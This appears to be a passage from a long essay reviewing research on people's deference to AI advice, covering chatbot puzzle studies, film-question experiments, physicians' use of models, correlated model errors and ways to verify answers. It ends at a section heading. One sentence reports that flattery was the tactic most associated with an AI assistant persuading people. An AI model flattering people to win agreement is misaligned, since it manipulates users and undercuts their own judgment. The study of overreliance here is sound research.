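Cognitive offloading means handing over part of a task while still taking responsibility for the result. For example, a bookkeeper might add up a column with a calculator and get a total that is smaller than one of the entries. A bookkeeper who has handed over only the arithmetic would notice this, while one who defers uncritically would write down the total.

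Automation bias, the term from cockpit research, refers to errors, and one kind, omission errors, involves no advice. Uncritical deference is a way of treating advice, and it can go on for a long time without causing an error, as it did with David.

Well-founded trust is harder to distinguish from uncritical deference, because a person with good reason to trust a model may also follow nearly all its advice. The difference should appear when the model turns out to be unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when this happens.

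Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation showed how the assistant's record affected people's willingness to follow its advice.

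When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for assistants that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so always being wrong did not make an assistant less persuasive. People tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start and to pull back only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

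Jones and colleagues also compared arguments for true and false answers from assistants with the same record, which is close to a direct test of uncritical deference. Arguments for true answers had an advantage only when people had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. But the questions were hard, and students in an earlier trial got 47% of them right, slightly worse than flipping a coin. People who know that little about a question have little basis for judging an argument, so a small gap between the two kinds of argument is less surprising here than it would be on a subject they knew.

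### Cognitive surrender in three experiments

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers to puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In Study 1, accuracy rose by about 25 points when the advice was right and fell by about 14 points when it was wrong. Average confidence rose by 11.7 points, and confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get wrong advice more often.

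The table covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, while the accuracy figures also include those on which they never did. The gaps and the d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 | 0.62 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 | 0.19 |
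| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 | −0.14 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 | 0.31 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 | 1.22 |

People in Study 1 followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time, and rejected it only 13 percentage points more often than they rejected right advice. This meets the definition of uncritical deference, but the 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's answer. Its wrong answers were ones that already tempt people, and people working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Like George, many of those who followed wrong advice would have given the same answer without it.

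The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, the whole drop came from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened it, and accuracy on those puzzles must have fallen by about 27 points. That is close to the gap between 79.8% and 54.2%, so wrong advice seems to have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about a quarter of the puzzles people asked about. The estimate is rough because people chose when to ask and may have done so on the puzzles they found hardest.

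### Time pressure

In Study 2, all 485 participants had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, placed at random, which measured how well they did alone. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People with a time limit opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without one. Those with a limit followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit had made them less selective than people without one, who weren't very selective either.

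Right advice partly protected people from the loss of accuracy caused by hurrying. Among those who opened the chatbot at least twice, accuracy with right advice fell only from 80.0% to 71.3% under the time limit. With wrong advice, it fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

Time pressure also seems to affect what people do after they reject an answer. In a separate tally of cases where people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, people under time pressure rejected the advice and found the right answer 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 13.8% of the time. Across all three studies, the figures were 19.7% and 7.1%. Someone with 30 seconds may suspect that an answer is wrong but not have time to work out a better one.

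### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants had a reason to be careful. They earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got no bonus or feedback.

People given pay and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at judging the advice rather than more suspicious of all of it. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from 7.6 to 34.5 points. Pay and feedback had by far the largest effect on the test for uncritical deference of all the changes Shaw and Nave tried.

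Part of the improvement probably came from participants working harder on the puzzles themselves. On the one puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with pay and feedback and 42.4% without. A person who has solved the bat-and-ball puzzle can tell that 10 cents is wrong without examining the chatbot's argument.

Wrong advice still did a lot of damage, as a comparison with what people could do alone shows.

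| Puzzles solved in Study 3 | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

The loss was, if anything, larger among people who got pay and feedback, because they were more accurate without the chatbot. This difference could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without it. Careful people were more accurate than careless ones whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but when it was wrong, even careful people did much worse than they did alone.

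Study 3 combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of the two mattered. Besides motivating people, the feedback showed them that a chatbot they might have expected to be right was wrong about half the time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people needed that kind of information to adjust.

In Study 3, participants also rated their confidence after every answer, which they had not done in Study 1. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and they were about as confident when its advice was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, but people's confidence was little help in spotting bad advice.

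### Who follows wrong advice

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In Study 1, a person whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. That is the difference between, for example, following it 80% of the time and about 93% of the time. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their ratings may partly reflect how well they thought the chatbot had served them.

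Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had the opposite association. Shaw and Nave measured it with a two-minute test. A score one standard deviation higher went with 77% lower odds of following wrong advice, which would lower the same person's chance of following it from 80% to about 48%. This may be weak evidence of skepticism towards AI. People who score well on such tests are also better at the puzzles, and they can reject a wrong answer because they know the right one. On a question about tax law or a rare disease, the same people might have no such advantage.

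People who enjoy effortful thinking were also more resistant when Shaw and Nave pooled their studies. Jones and colleagues found that these people were the hardest for an assistant to persuade, and that flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave separate cognitive surrender from offloading using cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They count a case as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the person rejected that answer and answered correctly. By this measure, 73.2% of cases were surrender. Pay and feedback reduced the share to 57.9%.

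The measure doesn't fit the definitions well. A person counts as having surrendered if she spends five minutes checking the chatbot's reasoning and makes the same mistake, and as having offloaded the puzzle even if she ignores the chatbot and solves it herself. To distinguish surrender from offloading, researchers would need to observe how people reached their answers, for example by recording how long they spent on the reply or asking them to think aloud. The 73.2% is best read as the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people failed to correct, for whatever reason.

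### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave present their results as support for a broader theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, a division Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3, which they describe as external to the brain, automated, data-driven and responsive to its surroundings.

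In Shaw and Nave's theory, a person facing a problem first has an intuition, and deliberates if something about it seems doubtful. AI can enter this process at several points. In offloading, the person deliberates, gets help from the AI and evaluates its answer. In cognitive surrender, the person forms a brief first impression, then adopts the AI's answer without deliberating. They also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person asks the AI before thinking about the question at all. They call AI a system rather than a tool because it can take over the reasoning that the person would otherwise have done by deliberating.

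In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) object that this behavior isn't new. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning also adopts someone else's judgment, and philosophers have long studied this as epistemic deference. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers as the chatbot would produce much the same results. If so, the results don't call for a new system of thought, any more than deferring to doctors does.

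Jones and colleagues have some evidence on this prediction. In their fourth experiment, AI assistants persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI assistants more. So people don't treat the two alike, but the human advisers were other participants, not doctors or other experts, and may have argued less well. Even if people do defer more to AI, that would be a difference of degree, and Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues say such a difference doesn't justify a new system.

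They also argue that the theory contradicts itself. Surrender means giving in to something outside oneself, so if people surrender to AI, AI is not one of their own mental systems. Shaw and Nave can reply that they place System 3 outside the brain and count it as part of a person's reasoning only because of its effects. This avoids the contradiction but gives "system" a different meaning for AI than for intuition and deliberation.

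The critics are defending a theory of their own, "System 0", in which AI selects and arranges information before a person begins to think, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above its results. They think experiments in which people choose to open a chatbot will become less representative as AI moves into the background.

System 3 also extends the two-system model of the mind, which psychologists dispute. De Neys (2022) argues in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that popular versions of the model rest on poorly conceived assumptions, including their account of how people switch from intuition to deliberation. The idea of cognitive surrender depends on that switch, since surrender is supposed to happen when AI keeps deliberation from starting.

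To add something, the theory should predict results that older ideas do not. Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with the help of the AI model Claude, points out that Shaw and Nave never show how their predictions differ from those of automation bias. Shaw and Nave do suggest one such test. If people follow AI mainly because they think it is accurate, they should follow it less after seeing it fail, whereas surrender should persist. In Study 3, people with feedback and pay followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the others. This result fits both explanations, because deference fell substantially but much of it remained. The experiments are good evidence that people adopt wrong answers from a chatbot, even if System 3 turns out to be only a new name for deference.

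### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments had to give an answer. Outside a test, people can also suspend judgment by declining to answer when they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined whether AI advice makes them less willing to do so.

In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, got these questions wrong almost every time. In Study 1a, people could ask the live model each question. From Study 1b on, they saw one of three answers the researchers had saved from it. Participants could always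 leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Studies 1 to 3 let people choose whether to see the AI's answer, while Study 4 displayed it automatically.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
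| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When AI advice was available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They also got fewer questions right, even though they answered more. In Study 2 without stakes, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% of all questions. About half of the additional wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", and the other half replaced an answer that would have been right. So the AI also led people to abandon answers they knew or could have guessed.

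Without stakes, people with AI scored close to what they would have scored by copying every answer. Under the researchers' scoring key, two of the 18 saved answers were acceptable, because one described a team's kit as white and another made the turtle green, so copying every answer would have earned about 11%. The groups with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

Study 2 also measured confidence. Without stakes, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 when they had no AI and 75.9 when they could consult it. If we read these ratings as probabilities, people without AI were very well calibrated on average, since they were right 28% of the time, while people with AI were overconfident by about 66 points. Some people without AI were presumably rating a blank or an "I don't know", which would have lowered their average, but that can't account for much of a gap this large.

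### What money changed

Putting money at stake helped a little, raising the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies when AI was available. People with money at stake asked for the AI's answer less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. In Study 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so those with money at stake must have rejected it more often.

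Even with money at stake, people still didn't act in their own interest. Under these rules, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, people without AI lost about 7 cents on average over the six questions and people with AI lost about 38 cents, while writing "I don't know" six times would have lost them nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline questions more often, but that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. They did not find this interaction in any of the three studies. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison depends on using percentage points, though. In relative terms, the share with AI quadrupled, from 2% to 8%.

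Money had a smaller effect here than pay and feedback together had in Shaw and Nave's Study 3. The comparison is loose because the film questions differed from the puzzles in many ways. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that nobody told the participants after each question whether the AI had been right. Another is that a person can work out the price of a ball with more effort, but can't work out the color of a turtle that she never saw or has forgotten.

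### Was it unreasonable to follow the film advice?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong. They saw an unnamed AI tool and had to guess how good it was from their experience with others. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models often answered correctly, though all three missed the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone used to models like these had some reason to expect a good answer.

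People who learn something useful should also say "I don't know" less often, so a fall in that answer from 44% to 3% would have been an improvement if the advice had been right 90% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people would respond the same way to advice that is usually right. Because nearly all of their advice was wrong, they also can't compare how often people follow right and wrong advice, which is the main test for uncritical deference. Their experiments show how far people will follow wrong advice and how confident it makes them, but not how well people distinguish it from right advice.

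### From planted errors to ordinary use

Shaw and Nave planted errors so that they could compare right and wrong advice on the same puzzles. In ordinary use, a model's mistakes fall mostly on questions that are hard for it, and these may be hard for the user too. If people follow more wrong advice on such questions, the difficulty could be the cause. Randomly choosing which puzzles get a wrong answer removes this problem.

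But planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Shaw and Nave's chatbot stated its wrong answers confidently, whereas a real model might hedge. However, anyone can check a bat-and-ball puzzle with simple arithmetic, while an invented court case or drug interaction may take an expert to spot. We therefore can't assume that the gap in these experiments would be the same size for legal or medical questions.

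The experiments also can't show how much harm deference does overall, because the researchers set the share of wrong advice at about half in Shaw and Nave's studies and nearly all in the film studies. The models they used, GPT-4o and Step 3.5 Flash, were weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Following a model that is rarely wrong does little harm, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be the best policy when the AI is better than the person. Their figures can be used to calculate how often the AI would have to be right.

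More accurate models may make people worse at rejecting wrong answers, since someone who rarely sees a mistake has less reason to look for one. Neither set of experiments tested this, and because each lasted a single session, they also can't show whether people lose skills by deferring to a model for months.

The participants had at most 20 cents and a lottery ticket at stake on an answer. Someone deciding about surgery would probably check more carefully. But professional training doesn't remove the problem. Wrong suggestions also misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial and the radiologists in the mammogram study. They too were in a study, with no patient waiting for the result, so how much professionals defer when a mistake would hurt someone remains largely unmeasured.

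## When deferring to a model is reasonable

David uncritically copied everything a model told him, but as long as the model was right more often than he was, he did better than he would have by working alone. More generally, deferring to a model is reasonable when it is more reliable than the person on the question at hand and the person can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If she overrides the model under those conditions, she will throw out more right answers than wrong ones, which lowers her accuracy.

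### Refusing to think for oneself

Philosophers first made this argument about human experts. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, but had no evidence of his own for it. A layperson may be unable to do the research behind such a belief, judge its quality or even understand it, but Hardwig holds that her belief is rational if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. She may raise objections, but she has to let the expert decide whether they are sound.

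Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. If the experts disagree and she can't rank them, he says she should suspend judgment or admit that her choice has no rational basis.

The philosopher Joseph Raz added an argument about track records, which Lackey (2018) quotes in full in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose I make up my mind first and then give extra weight to an authority that is wrong less often than I am. I will make mistakes at the authority's rate where I end up agreeing with it, but at my own higher rate where I still disagree. So I can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

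Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief. In her view, an authority's testimony "preempts" a person's own reasons, replacing them instead of being weighed alongside them. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. Zagzebski's authorities can be objects as well as people, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

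She also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5% of flashes (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

Lackey objects that people need their own reasons to notice when an authority has gone wrong. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, and preemption was supposed to rule out that comparison. Someone who has set her own evidence aside also has no way to choose between two authorities who disagree. Lackey concludes that we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony as evidence alongside everything else we know. Against Lackey, Hexsel defends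 a narrower version of preemption that allows a layperson to rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. With exceptions like these, the two sides would often give the same practical advice.

### What a person's own judgment can add

To see how much of Raz's argument still holds, suppose Helen is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent.

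| | Share of questions | Chance that the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Helen and the model agree | 66% | 95% |
| Helen and the model disagree | 34% | 79% |

If Helen weighs the evidence correctly and knows nothing else about a question, she will always give the model's answer, as Raz recommends, and be right 90% of the time. Her own judgment never changes her answer, but she can still use it to identify which answers to doubt, so she has a reason to keep thinking about the questions.

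Raz's argument also assumes that when I override the authority, I am wrong as often as usual. That depends on when I override it. If Helen overrides the model at random on a fifth of their disagreements, her accuracy drops from 90% to 86%. If she overrides it only when she is nearly certain, on 5% of all questions, and is right on four out of five of those, her accuracy rises to 93%.

Lackey recommends policies such as following an authority except when a person is certain that it is wrong. Such a policy is better than always following the authority only if the person's certainty is a good guide to when the authority is wrong. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, people were about as confident when the chatbot's advice was wrong as when it was right, so many of them would have had trouble using such a policy.

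### How often the model has to be right

The first experiment by Shaw and Nave lets us calculate how reliable a chatbot must be before having it helps. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. If it is right on a share r of the puzzles, their average accuracy is

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) = 31.5 + 39.5r

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The chatbot therefore raises average accuracy once r exceeds 14.3/39.5, or about 0.36. It could be wrong on more than 60% of the puzzles without lowering average accuracy. The threshold is this low because people did not open the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, and because they would have given many of its wrong answers anyway.

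| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy of people with the chatbot | Accuracy from copying every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 36% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% | 61% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 100% | 71% | 100% |

Both defenders and critics of deference can cite this experiment. Accuracy rose from about 46% to 51% even though half of the advice was wrong, but confidence rose by more, so the excess of confidence over accuracy grew from about 19.5 percentage points to 26.

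The staking formula, in which people commit more to answers they are surer of, puts the two effects on one scale. By this formula, people with the chatbot still did slightly better, with a payoff of 0.098 compared with 0.086 for people working alone. But their extra confidence means the chatbot has to be more accurate for them to gain from it. If confidence stayed at 77% whatever the quality of the advice, the chatbot would have to be right about 46% of the time, instead of 36%.

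The table also shows that participants would have solved more puzzles by always copying the chatbot's answer if it were right more than about 52% of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved only 67% of the puzzles by behaving as they did, mostly because they so often didn't ask it.

These figures depend on people behaving the same way whatever r is, but the experiment tested only an r of about one half. People who kept getting good answers would probably open the chatbot more often and check it less, which would increase both their gains from its right answers and their losses from its wrong ones. People who learned that it was usually wrong would rely on it less, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

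The threshold also depends on how well people do alone. The same calculation for Study 3 gives about 0.31 for people without pay or feedback and 0.53 for people with both, who solved more puzzles unaided. At the actual rate of one half, the group with pay and feedback gained nothing on average from having the chatbot. Both thresholds are rough because each person in that study solved only one puzzle alone.

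### A good record on other questions

Nobody knows how likely a model is to be right on the particular question they are about to ask. They may know how often it is right in general, but that average covers many kinds of question. Suppose a model is right on 95% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, and that nine questions in ten are common. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If Helen is right 70% of the time on both kinds and goes by the model's overall accuracy, she will always defer to it, although she would do better answering the rare questions herself.

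A model's accuracy on medical questions can depend heavily on the type of question. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 92.7% of dermatology exam questions correctly, but only 77.1% of questions based on case reports published after its training. The exam questions were multiple-choice and the others were open-ended, so part of the drop may come from the format. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) kept the format the same but changed case details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right recommendations. Every model they tested did worse on the altered cases.

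A model's general track record is weak evidence about an unusual case. The record is better evidence when somebody has tested the model on questions of the same kind, asked in the same way, and the user can recognize which kind of question she has. The consultants Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied often couldn't tell which kind they had, even in their own field.

### Experts who can catch some errors

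The second premise is that the person can't tell the model's errors from its successes. That is often true of laypeople, but experts can catch some errors. Chanda and colleagues tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 questions alone and then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited. The system used Llama 4 Scout, which anyone can download. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

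| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

In the 48 cases where only the physician was right, physicians kept their answer 31 times. They could evidently recognize many of the system's errors, so the second premise was false for them. But in the 171 cases where only the system was right, they switched to its answer 110 times and stayed wrong in the other 61.

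If the physicians had copied the system every time, they would have been right in 644 of 736 cases (87.5%), about 5 percentage points better than they did. Always choosing correctly between their own answer and the system's would have given 94%. An expert does better than copying a model only if she gains more by catching its errors than she loses by rejecting its good advice, and these physicians lost more than they gained.

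Whether the physicians resisted a wrong answer also seemed to depend on the sources that came with it. They kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the system's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly.

### Rejecting good advice

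Other recent studies find the same failure, which researchers call underreliance. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than physicians with conventional resources, but their plans scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some didn't use the AI. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and GPT-5.4's own.

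Part of this gap may come from how physicians write plans. The scoring penalized missing steps, including advice to the patient and follow-up visits, which a physician may leave out of a written plan because she takes them for granted. The physicians' plans also contained good steps that the AI had missed, so neither could simply replace the other.

Studies of medical diagnosis show a similar pattern. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that specialists who were wrong at first corrected themselves in only 35% to 47% of cases after seeing an AI's suggestions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

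People who consider themselves experts may also grow tired of advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with advice from an AI that was always appropriate. People who rated their own expertise highly accepted less of the advice as the session went on. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so bad experiences can't explain the decline. The researchers attribute it to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own view.

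However, distrusting a chatbot is not always a mistake. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people factual questions with a chatbot's answers and let them search the web. Some people checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot, which the researchers count as underreliance. But the researchers had made the chatbot wrong on half of the questions, so checking every answer was sensible in that experiment, even if people did it for the wrong reason.

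### When everyone follows the same model

Deference can be reasonable for each person and still make a group less accurate. Under Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If eleven such judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time.

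If several judges vote on the same question and each is right less than 80% of the time, a judge who copies a model that is right 80% of the time becomes more accurate. But all the copied votes are right or wrong together.

| Judges who copy the model | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 6 or more | 80% |

One or two copied votes help slightly, because the model is more accurate than the judges it replaces. Once six of the eleven judges copy it, their votes decide the outcome regardless of how the other five vote. Copying has then made each of the six more accurate but lowered the group's accuracy by 12 points.

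Most real groups would lose less, because their members' errors also overlap and their majority would be right less than 92% of the time to begin with. There would be no loss if the model were right more than 92% of the time, but everyone would still make its remaining errors together, and nobody would be left to object.

Agreement among advisers is also less reassuring when they rely on the same model. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for how often a unanimous group is right if its members are independent. Three independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions are right about 98% of the time when they all agree. If all three got their answer from one model that is right 80% of the time, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree.

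Consulting several models helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote often missed it. Copies of a single model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

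*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates the overlap, because Spiro measured error by subtracting the outcome from each forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

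Spiro also looked for signs that these shared errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT came out. He found none, but his study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The site's users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much better than the models'.

Models from different companies differ in some useful ways. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from several companies wrote better medical recommendations than a single company's models reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model did the final review.

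### A calculator, a patient and a specialist

A calculator is the easiest case, and Shaw and Nave use it as an example of harmless offloading. Both premises of the argument for deference hold because a calculator is far more reliable than a person at arithmetic and about equally reliable on every calculation within its range. Its general record is therefore good evidence about the next answer. Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers in her head and gets a different result from the calculator should assume that she made the mistake. A language model can be very good at arithmetic, but that doesn't give her the same assurance about its answer to a question in law or medicine.

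If a patient can't check a diagnosis and must choose between his own guess and that of a model that has done well on similar cases, he should prefer the model's. Hardwig says that a patient should not diagnose himself even when medical opinions conflict, and even if he has read up on the problem.

But patients often have other options, such as seeing a doctor, who can examine them and ask about symptoms they didn't think to mention. If the doctor and the model agree, this should reassure patients less when the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about hospitals, where using a model as a second reader improves safety only if the model doesn't miss the same cases as the clinician.

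If no doctor is available, the alternative to a model's advice may be doing nothing. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, advice from individual AI systems could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. That favors following the advice. However, physicians wrote the case descriptions, and patients describing their own illnesses may leave out the most important details.

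Whether a specialist should defer to a model depends on which of them is usually right when they disagree, not on which is better in general. In the study of physicians by Chanda and colleagues, either the physician or the system, but not both, was right at first in 219 cases. The system was right in 171 of these, or 78%, so a similar physician with no special information about the case should usually switch to the system's answer. Someone who knows her field better than the model does should usually keep her own answer. People who were good at classifying birds could often do this in a study cited by Vaccaro and colleagues.

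Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule for such cases. A person should defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making certain errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The person has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

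The third exception could apply very often. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions. Anyone who consulted two of them would regularly have to avoid deferring to either.

The fourth is the most useful to a specialist but also the easiest to abuse, since almost anyone who disagrees with a model can think of something it might have overlooked. It is convincing when she can name the missing fact and explain why it changes the answer, for example that she felt a lump nobody described to the model. If she only feels sure, she is relying on the kind of confidence that led physicians to stick with a wrong answer in 61 cases where the system had given them the right one.

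## Verification: what counts as checking an answer

Verification means testing a model's claim against something other than the model's own assurance. A specialist who disagrees with a model can look for evidence that would settle the matter, rather than choosing between its answer and her own confidence. The less a test has in common with whatever produced the answer, the less likely it is to repeat the same mistake.

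### From the same model to the real world

Suppose a model tells Emma that her new shelf will hold 40 kilograms because its four screws can each carry 10. The table lists five ways to check this, from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the answer | How it could miss a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model "are you sure?" | The program, its training and the conversation so far | The model repeats the claim with more reasons |
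| Asking another model | Much of the training text | Both models learned the same wrong figure |
| Opening the source the model cited | The model's choice of source | The page describes a different screw |
| Recomputing | The figures Emma starts from | Four times 10 is 40, but each screw carries only 5 |
| Loading the shelf with 40 kilograms of sand | Almost nothing | The shelf holds for a day and collapses after a month |

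A useful check would probably give a different result if the answer were wrong. Independence from the model isn't enough to ensure this. A coin toss is independent, but heads is equally likely whether or not the shelf is safe. The best check also depends on which mistake is likely, since recomputing is an excellent way to catch a model's arithmetic errors but can't catch errors in the figures it started from.

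The order in the table isn't fixed either. Opening a source is a stronger check if Emma finds the manufacturer's data sheet herself than if she opens the page the model picked, because the model may have passed over pages that contradict its answer. A second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when models make the same mistakes, as they did on the Colombian law questions.

### Asking "are you sure?"

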